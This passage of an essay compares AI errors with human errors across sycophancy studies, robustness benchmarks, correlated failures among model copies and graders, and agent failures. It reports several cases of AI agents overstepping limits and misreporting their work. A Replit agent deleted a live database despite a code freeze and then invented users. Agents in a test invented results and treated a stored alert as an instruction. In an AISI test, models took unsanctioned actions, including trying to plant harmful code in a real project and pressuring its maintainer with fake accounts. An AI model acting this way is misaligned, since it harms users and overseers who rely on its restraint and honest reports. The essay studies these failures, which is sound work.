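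Part of the large model's gain may come from the scoring. With the standard prompts, it scored only 47% to 83% on a set of grade-school maths problems that good models solve almost perfectly. It may have lost marks because its answers were too long or in the wrong form. If so, a prompt could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

The same search also found prompts that made models choose the first option, give wrong answers, or answer maths problems with an even or a prime number. These prompts usually worked better than direct instructions. Some were related to the goal, since the researchers asked for prompts on themes of misdirection to get wrong answers, and on themes of coming first to get the first option. A person might also pick up such a hint, but would be unlikely to follow it more reliably than a direct instruction.

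### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, examined what happens to both when a user keeps objecting. They asked a question and then challenged the answer eight times without giving new evidence, for example by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed or suggesting a wrong answer.

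With reasoning switched on, the open model Qwen3-32B changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 12.0% of a set of general-knowledge questions. In 50.7% of these cases, the model's reasoning still reached the correct answer when it first gave a wrong one. In one example, the user asked only whether the model was sure. The model worked through the question again, concluded in its reasoning that C was right, and answered D.

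With reasoning switched off, the model gave in more often, on 30.1% of the questions, but the text before the answer supported the correct option in only 12.8% of those cases. Multiplying the figures suggests that the model gave a wrong answer after correct working on about 6% of questions with reasoning and 4% without.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-32B itself to judge which answer each piece of reasoning supported. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, agreed with 86% of the labels for correct reasoning with a wrong answer and disagreed outright with 1%. A second open model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed this mismatch at a similar rate on another set of questions. Gemma-4-31B, run without its built-in reasoning mode, showed it in about a fifth of its changed answers. The experiments did not include a frontier model.

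Some exam candidates give in under pressure. A candidate who works out that the answer is C but writes D has made what Norman would call a slip, and the usual remedy is to ask the candidate to check. With these models, asking the model to check can cause the error. Changing the model's answer to match its reasoning did more harm than good, because under pressure the reasoning also mentioned the option the user had pushed.

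### Rearranged problems and frontier models

The models tested in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) include frontier models from 2026. The paper takes problems from two years of a well-known American mathematics competition and rearranges the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of words, weaving two problems together, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The numbers and the solution stay the same, and the prompt explains any rule a model needs to recover the original text.

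GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models lost much more, with average drops of 47% for a Qwen3 model and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Models read text in chunks that are often whole words or parts of words, and rearrangements that broke words into single characters reduced accuracy the most.

Even a strong model could be sensitive to a detail that would matter little to a person working on paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the problems from one of the two years when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns.

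Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. A human candidate would be very unlikely to refuse a scrambled exam paper as an attack, so a test built from human errors would not check for this.

In another experiment, the models had to solve several unaltered problems in a row within one query. The open models became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems rose. The likely cause is that the earlier working remains in the text the model is processing. Although the effect resembles fatigue, which a person needs rest to recover from, a fresh conversation would remove the earlier working at once.

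The benchmark suggests that the best models had largely overcome this weakness by spring 2026, though newer versions have since replaced all three. It doesn't show that they resist other changes, because its rearrangements were fixed in advance. The KataGo adversaries, by contrast, adapted to their opponent, and KataGo also looked safe until someone trained a new adversary against it.

### Are people so different?

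People misjudge pictures and wording too. Yang and colleagues compare their distractors to the flanker task, an experiment in which people respond more slowly and less accurately when irrelevant symbols surround the one they have to identify. Some of the rearranged problems would also take a person a long time to decode, and people would make copying errors as they did so. To show that such changes break models "but not people", researchers need to test people on the same items under the same conditions.

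Some adversarial pictures affect people who see them only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to mislead several image networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The viewers made more mistakes than when the same pattern of changes was added upside down. This fits the finding that people who take only a brief look share errors with the best vision models about as much as with one another. Human vision may at first use some of the same faint patterns as the models and correct the impression later.

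When a small change to an image misleads people, a longer look usually corrects the mistake. The Go program KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack even with ten million search visits per move. People also share their illusions, so psychologists have catalogued them and examiners can test for them. The ring attack exploits an error that amateurs do not make, so a catalogue based on human play would not have included it.

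### Do such inputs matter in ordinary use?

Most users will never encounter an input optimised to make a model fail. The ring weakness does little harm to someone who uses KataGo to analyse games, and a developer could reasonably fix more common faults first. Before 2022, the ring weakness accounted for almost none of KataGo's errors.

How much a failure matters can change quickly if someone gains from causing it. After Wang and colleagues published the attack, other players learned it and used it against several programs. An attacker chooses inputs that cause the failure, so a low failure rate on typical inputs gives little protection to a system that screens payments or filters fraud, or to an agent that reads documents where strangers can hide instructions.

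Other changes occur in ordinary use, without an attacker, as when customers include irrelevant details in their questions or users ask a model whether it is sure. A developer can easily test for these by repeating ordinary exam questions with extra sentences, or by objecting to the model's answers a few times, and counting how many answers change. Optimised weaknesses like the ring are harder to find. Finding the one in KataGo took a program trained for the purpose.

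## Failures that every copy shares

An attacker who finds an input that beats one copy of KataGo can use it against every copy of the same version. Ordinary mistakes also repeat across copies. A licensing exam tests one person at a time, and the people who rely on it assume, usually without saying so, that the next person will make different mistakes. A second doctor, for example, may notice what the first one missed. When a company runs thousands of copies of one AI system, passing such an exam shows how often one copy fails but not how many fail together.

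### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose 1,000 workers each handle the same case on the same day, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The expected number of errors is 10, whether the workers are people or copies of a program. If they err independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so almost every day has between one and 20 errors. If the workers are identical, they are all correct or all wrong together, so on average there are no errors on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 errors on the other day, with a standard deviation of about 99.

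Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. For n workers with error rate p, the variance of the number of errors is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two workers. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail together. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 32, because 1,000 workers form nearly 500,000 pairs.

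Copies of an LLM don't behave identically, because their choice of words is partly random. But even the least consistent model in the winding-path experiment had an agreement of 0.64 between runs, and a correlation of that size would still give a standard deviation of about 80. If 1,000 copies each handle an unrelated case, their errors spread out much as they would among independent people. Many copies can fail together when an event such as a redesigned form or a power cut gives them all the same input.

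Correlation also weakens review. If two reviewers each err on a share p of cases, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, both are wrong on 3.9%, or about one in 26. The second reviewer would still be right 95% of the time overall, but would miss 78% of the first reviewer's errors.

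| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation, 1,000 workers with a 1% error rate | Both reviewers wrong, 5% error rate each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.7% |
| 0.39 | 62 | 2.1% |
| 0.77 | 87 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 99 | 5% |

### Independently written programs

Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single cause disabling several parts that were supposed to back each other up. In a simple model, a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that hit all the parts at once. If two parts each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, they fail together once in a million uses. If β is 10%, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Adding a third part barely improves on that, because the shared cause disables it too.

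Software engineers hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, several programs written from one specification run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability rests on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

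Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

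Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have done so on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The shared faults were ordinary human mistakes. Several programs checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

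Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it does not work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combinations of 23 models, three programming languages and five coding tools produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times among the students.

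The 21 AI-written programs that did fail, however, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, 121 had identical failures, which is consistent with a group of about 16 programs that all failed on the same inputs. Most of these shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several coding tools, although none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

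Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. This is because a vote corrects for a fault that only one program has, but not for a fault that two of the three share.

### The same wrong answer from different models

Buying models from several suppliers may give a company less variety than it hopes for, because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a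 larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression on the 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of their shared errors. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%.

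Random choice is a weak baseline for judging this agreement. Wrong options often match a common misunderstanding, so students would also pick some of them far more often than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, which could explain why accurate models converge on them. They did not compare the models with people, so the 60% shows that different models vary less in their errors than a buyer might expect, but not that they vary less than a group of people would.

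They also simulated how shared judgments would affect job applicants. Twenty LLMs scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different LLMs, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same LLM, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people.

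Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and the simulated firms all advertised the same job. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better on average when the firms shared a model, because those whom the model favoured could choose among several offers.

### AI systems that grade other AI systems

Developers often use one LLM to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If both models share a misunderstanding, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct.

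Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the model grading it would answer 80 correctly. The grader is wrong on 15 of the questions that the first model got wrong and on five that it got right. The grader rejects those five right answers, which leaves 65. If the two models chose the same wrong option on a third of their 15 shared errors, the grader would accept five wrong answers, and the score would match the true 70 by luck. If they chose the same wrong option on 60% of those errors, the grader would accept nine wrong answers, and the score would be 74.

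Kim and colleagues used the answers of accurate models as the answer key. Each model's key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the grading model had got wrong.

A panel of graders is a common remedy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct.

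The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. For k graders with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more graders of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, graders with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent graders, even with weights set using the correct answers.

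Agreement among the graders was weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it looked. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the main questions, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Nine independent graders of this quality would almost never all be wrong on the same question. People disagreed on many of the questions, so graders might do better when checking clear-cut answers.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

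In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested voting on a harder subject. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

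The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help because the models fail together. A law firm that did not know which model was best would have gained from a vote, though it would have done better with the best model if it had already tested them.

Some of the shared failures also came from the questions. Several of the hardest asked about a document the models had not received, or about court rulings too recent for their training data. One had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to avoid options such as "both" or "none of the above" when these were correct. A vote among the models cannot supply a missing document, although a model with access to current legal sources might find it.

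### Are people's errors more independent?

The largest reported correlation between AI systems' errors comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

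Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. The way errors are measured also raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors, since both are off by half in the same direction. Even if two forecasters picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, their errors would correlate at about 0.8 on questions where yes and no were equally likely. That correlation would arise without any shared beliefs, because both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes.

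For the same reason, 0.77 can't be used directly as the correlation between two reviewers who are each either right or wrong. Kohli's 0.39 is closer to the kind of correlation the reviewer formula uses, but it comes from graders who were wrong about a third of the time and may not hold for more accurate graders.

Professional economists are a closer comparison, because researchers measure their errors the same way, as the forecast minus what happened. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a long-running American survey of professional forecasters to estimate how strongly their errors correlate. The estimates are 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The correlations for the three LLMs fall between these two ranges.

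Economists rely on much of the same data and all miss the same recessions, so their errors need not reveal a shared flaw in reasoning either. The consequence for anyone averaging their forecasts is the same as with AI systems. For k forecasts with correlation ρ, the average has a mean squared error of

(σ² / k)[1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the mean squared error of a single forecast. However many forecasters take part, averaging can't reduce the error below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.8, even an enormous panel removes only a fifth of it. Diebold and colleagues found that five to ten forecasters captured most of the benefit.

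Kohli also gives human figures for the three question sets used to test the graders. People's judgments were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine LLMs. This suggests that people err more independently, but the comparison probably makes them look more independent than they are. The human labellers' majority view defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

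Errors can be correlated among people as well as machines. Students who never spoke to each other wrote programs with the same faults. But no two people are as alike as two copies of one program, and few employers depend on thousands of people who would all misread a case in the same way. Different models fall somewhere between copies of one program and separate people, and nobody appears to have measured precisely where on a task that matters.

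Some of the errors that models share may come from people. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" in much the same subject areas as the LLMs later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five subject areas and could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, a catalogue of human forecasting biases would describe some of the models' shared errors well, but a test of one model would still not show how many users were receiving the same bad forecast.

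### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a careful driver would. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

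Each request was reasonable on its own. A careful examiner who tested one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have approved when it asked for help. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. They easily handle the ten requests a minute that come in on a normal day. If 500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 25 minutes and holds up the cars behind it on the road.

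Before Waymo had published its account, Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, suggested other possible contributors in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected whatever the assistants proposed. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also have made delays much longer than the shortage of assistants alone would explain. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

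Human drivers also had trouble, but they did not all depend on the same group of assistants for permission to proceed. The dark signals caused gridlock across the city, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections.

Waymo says it set up these requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that the approach had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also removes a check on the cars' decisions.

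### Shared model or shared infrastructure

Failures that look alike to an onlooker can need different repairs. In the August 2025 school-bus fault, every car ran the same faulty software, and testing a single car on a track could have revealed the problem. A second company's cars with different software would not have had the fault, even if they had used the same remote assistants.

By Waymo's account, the failure during the blackout was mainly one of shared infrastructure. A single car with an assistant free to answer would probably have crossed the intersection without delay. Replacing half the fleet with another company's cars might not have helped if those cars had relied on the same assistants. The shared software still contributed, because it made so many cars respond to the outage by requesting help.

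An investigator can separate the two causes by replaying the event with one copy while everything it depends on works normally. If the copy fails again, the fault is in the model or the rules around it. If it fails only when many other copies are running, or when a service they all use goes down, the fault is in the infrastructure they share.

The same check applies to the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026. A fault in the driving software should recur when one car encounters the same conditions again. A failed server or network connection could stop every car at once even if the driving software made no errors, and no driving test of a single car would reveal it.

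### What a test of many copies would measure

An examiner has to test every driver separately, but testing one copy of an AI system gives evidence about all copies of that version, and a developer can repair them all with one update. However, an average error rate doesn't show whether copies fail on the same cases. If two systems each fail on 1% of runs, every copy of one may fail on the same 1% of cases, while each copy of the other fails on a different 1%. The examiner can tell the two systems apart by giving each case to many copies and recording how often most of them fail together.

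An examiner should test a reviewer on cases that the first system got wrong, mixed with enough correct ones that the reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. This measures the share of the first system's errors that the reviewer misses, which a developer needs to know and can't learn from the reviewer's overall accuracy. A developer might sensibly choose the less accurate of two reviewers if its errors overlap less with those of the system it checks.

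Much of the data needed to measure shared errors among models from different companies already exists. Public leaderboards usually give all models the same questions, so their operators could publish how often each pair gives the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues urge them to do this continuously. They add that some laws require companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely examined what happens when several firms use the same algorithm or similar ones.

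Shared infrastructure needs a load test. For a robotaxi fleet, the examiner could simulate a citywide power cut, a lost network connection or a sudden shortage of assistants. The examiner could then measure how many cars send a request for help in the same minute, how long the slowest answer takes and how many cars end up blocking one another. The examiner should also check what a car does while it waits. Smith has argued for years that the main industry standard should set minimum requirements for the condition in which an automated car may come to rest, so that stopping in a lane of traffic would not meet them.

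Such tests can find correlated failures more easily than they can rule them out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. A short test can also easily miss shared faults. At least two of the student programs failed together on 1,255 of a million cases, so a random set of 200 cases would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including any of those.

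## Errors of AI agents that act over many steps

The 200 random cases that Knight and Leveson used to screen their students' programs were independent, so a mistake on one case had no effect on the next. An agent's mistakes carry over to later steps. If it opens the wrong file at the start of a task, it may then make twenty changes to that file, each sensible given the one before.

### The agent loop

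The LLM in an agent starts from a text that contains the user's task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command that runs a program. It writes a short plan and then a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as which file to open. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model processes the longer text and chooses the next step. This loop repeats until the model stops calling tools or reaches a step limit. A trace is the ordered record of these steps, tool calls and results. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) explain in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that most current agents still use a version of this loop, which the ReAct method introduced in 2023.

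An agent can make an error at any step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of error in three groups. Reasoning errors include overlooking information that appeared earlier in the text. Control errors include repeating steps and stopping before the task is finished. Action errors include calling a tool that does not fit the agent's own plan. An early error does not always make the task fail, because a capable agent may notice and correct it.

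Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. If it repaired none of its errors, it would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. If it noticed and repaired nine errors out of ten, it would complete about 90% of the 100-step tasks too. An exam made up of separate questions can measure the error rate, but not how often the agent repairs its errors.

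The chance of an error can also rise as the text grows. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of other interactions. The necessary information was still in the text, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck repeating themselves. Agents now handle much longer tasks, so these rates are out of date.

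### Where failures arise in practice

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 agent failures from public bug reports and code changes in 229 GitHub projects. They recorded what went wrong, at which stage, and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. They attributed 51.7% of the failures to the agent and 47.5% to outside conditions, such as a service that was down or had changed its format. The other ten failures were mixed.

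An outside fault and an agent's own error can look the same to the user. If a tool call fails, the agent may have invented one of the values it sent, or the request may have been correct and the service unavailable. The repairs differ, however. Li and colleagues inspected 50 episodes and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 were outside faults, and developers fixed all ten without changing the agent. The agent was responsible for the other seven, and developers changed it in four of them.

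An examiner who gives an agent only working tools will not find out how it copes when one breaks. Tests of people are a good model, since flight instructors routinely simulate engine failures.

About 77% of the GitHub episodes arose while the agent was carrying out its steps and 6% while it was planning. Among 397 failures that Li and colleagues collected from research papers, the shares were 31% and 25%. A catalogue compiled from papers alone would therefore put far more weight on planning than one compiled from GitHub.

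Neither collection shows how common these failures are in use, as Li and colleagues stress. A developer can easily report an error message but may never notice that an agent chose a poor plan. The GitHub search ended in August 2025, so the episodes come from older agents. The labels are reasonably reliable. When a second person labelled 150 episodes, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on who or what was responsible and 0.65 on the type of failure.

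### Six agent errors and their human counterparts

To judge whether a test based on human error would catch an agent's error, an examiner can ask whether a taxonomy of human error has a category for it, whether it has the same cause in agents as in people, and whether a test item written to trigger the human version would also trigger the agent's.

| Agent error | Closest human category | Does the human cause apply? | Would a test for the human version trigger it? |
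|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the name of a file, table or tool | Lapse of memory, or confabulation | Partly: both fill a gap with something familiar, but the agent never knew the name | Seldom, because people usually look up a name they don't know |
| Replacing a missing item with a plausible one | Mistake | Partly: a helpful clerk might do the same | Yes, if the test asks for something that does not exist |
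| Obeying text found in a document | Falling for a fraud | Mostly not: the model receives instructions and data as one text | Only where the text would also fool a person |
| Looping endlessly | Perseveration, which clinicians see after some brain injuries | No | No, because a healthy candidate gives up or asks for help |
| Losing earlier instructions | Lapse | Partly: new text can displace the instruction, but the instruction is still there to read | Often, if something interrupts the task |
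| Falsely reporting success | Violation if deliberate, otherwise a mistake | Often unclear | Only if the examiner checks the work as well as the report |

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives examples of most of these errors. Roig read 900 traces by hand, from three open models that each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks included creating folders, copying lines from a long file and answering questions from a database. Roig noted patterns as they appeared instead of starting from a list. Four recurred: acting without checking first, replacing missing items with plausible ones, getting distracted by irrelevant data, and breaking down under load.

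IBM's Granite 4 Small often started a database task by guessing table names, querying "orders" when the table was called "enterprise_orders". It succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts at one such task, and in all 30 when the instructions told it to look up the database's structure first. Roig calls the guessing "very non-human-like", and someone testing human analysts would have little reason to check for it. But a developer who knows about the error can remove it by adding one sentence to the instructions.

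DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three models, had trouble with questions about companies that were not in the database, for which the right answer was 0. In some runs it found that the company was missing, then reported the figures of one with a similar name, often noting the substitution in its reasoning. A hint to examine the structure first and to answer 0 for missing companies raised its average success rate from 53% to 87.5%, though it is unclear how much each instruction contributed. Human exams seldom include questions about things that don't exist, because candidates regard them as tricks. The models tested on Colombian law questions had a similar weakness with "none of the above".

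Getting stuck in a loop is the agent error least like human error, and exams for people don't check for it. In one trace, Granite left the closing bracket off a tool call, received an error message and failed to fix the call in 19 more attempts. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model from Meta, failed 28 of 30 attempts at a task with four spreadsheets, and in 14 of those it ended up repeating the same fragments of text.

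A test for human lapses would do better at catching agents that lose track of an instruction. The model Maverick was once told exactly where to create a set of folders. When a tool then returned the address of a different folder, Maverick started building there and did not go back to the original address. A flight instructor creates much the same situation by interrupting a checklist with a radio call.

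Maverick also made up results. After failing to get its program to work, it wrote that it would use "a hypothetical example" and saved its answer as 100 total customers with an average age of 35.5. A grader would mark these numbers wrong but, without reading the trace, could not tell that the model had invented them. Inventing results is a more serious problem than making an arithmetic mistake.

Even DeepSeek failed 10 of 30 attempts when a database contained extra tables, each time by using a price column that the calculation did not need. Exam writers often include irrelevant numbers to mislead people, so a test based on human error might well have found this weakness.

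The three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so current agents probably make these errors less often. Training can greatly change an agent's reliability. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, while its predecessor V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Roig could compare every result with a known answer. The users of a running agent usually can't, so a failure may go unnoticed for weeks. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied silent failures in a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and Wu had protected it with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures lasted from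 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of them.

One of these incidents shows how an agent can mistake text it comes across for an instruction. The system had stored an alert from a monitoring program in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. Nobody had planted the alert, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by putting an instruction in an email or a web page. A person asked to summarise a letter would be unlikely to carry out an order in it addressed to whoever reads it. Fraud training prepares people for messages that seem to come from a boss or a bank, so a test based on it would omit many of the texts that can redirect an agent.

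In another incident, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up where the assistant's notes should have been. An LLM assigned to find connections among the notes then wrote an analysis of a "crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no such crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the user as a normal digest. This is close to confabulation, but a test for human analysts would use misleading notes rather than a page of error codes, because an analyst who received error codes would ask what had gone wrong.

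Wu counts four fabrications of this kind and treats them as specific to systems that generate language. However, one of the four shows that conventional software can also report success falsely. The LLM had not responded, and an ordinary backup script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the LLM had written it.

Wu then asked whether the checks that existed before each of 15 incidents could have caught it. None would have done so fully, and two would have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover that kind of problem because nobody had thought of it. The checks added afterwards would largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. A catalogue of human errors likewise protects best against what someone has already seen.

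The score of zero out of 15 partly results from how Wu chose the incidents. A failure that an existing check caught early would not have been silent, so it would not have entered the study. Wu makes this point about the automated tests, and it applies to the checks too. Wu also warns that the record omits failures nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so the longest silent failure may have lasted well over 60 days. The study covers one system, whose operator classified the incidents with an AI assistant that had helped build the system.

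### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, a ban on further changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted his live database and then produced false reports and user data. Cybernews (2025) puts the number of invented users at 4,000. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but many of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts.

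In Reason's terms, the deletion was a lapse if the agent had lost track of the freeze and a mistake if it had wrongly concluded that the freeze did not apply. If it had considered the freeze and gone ahead anyway, the closest category would be a violation. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of the cause. An LLM generates an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text, and after such an accident people often say they panicked. Norman could ask people immediately after a slip what they had meant to do, and could give their answers some weight.

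Human engineers sometimes delete live databases too, so a test based on their errors might have included a code freeze. It would have been less likely to check whether the agent filled a database with fictional people afterwards.

Replit made a repeat less likely without settling the cause. Masad said the company had begun automatically separating live databases from those used for development. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whether through a lapse, a mistake or a violation. He said Replit had also improved the restore function and was adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

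### An attack during a cybersecurity test

In July 2026, AI agents took action against real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test was meant to measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

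The technical report, which the programmer Willison quotes, gives 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

AISI had set up the challenges incorrectly, and they had no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, the institute said this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive approaches. The institute had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that they needed this instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend.

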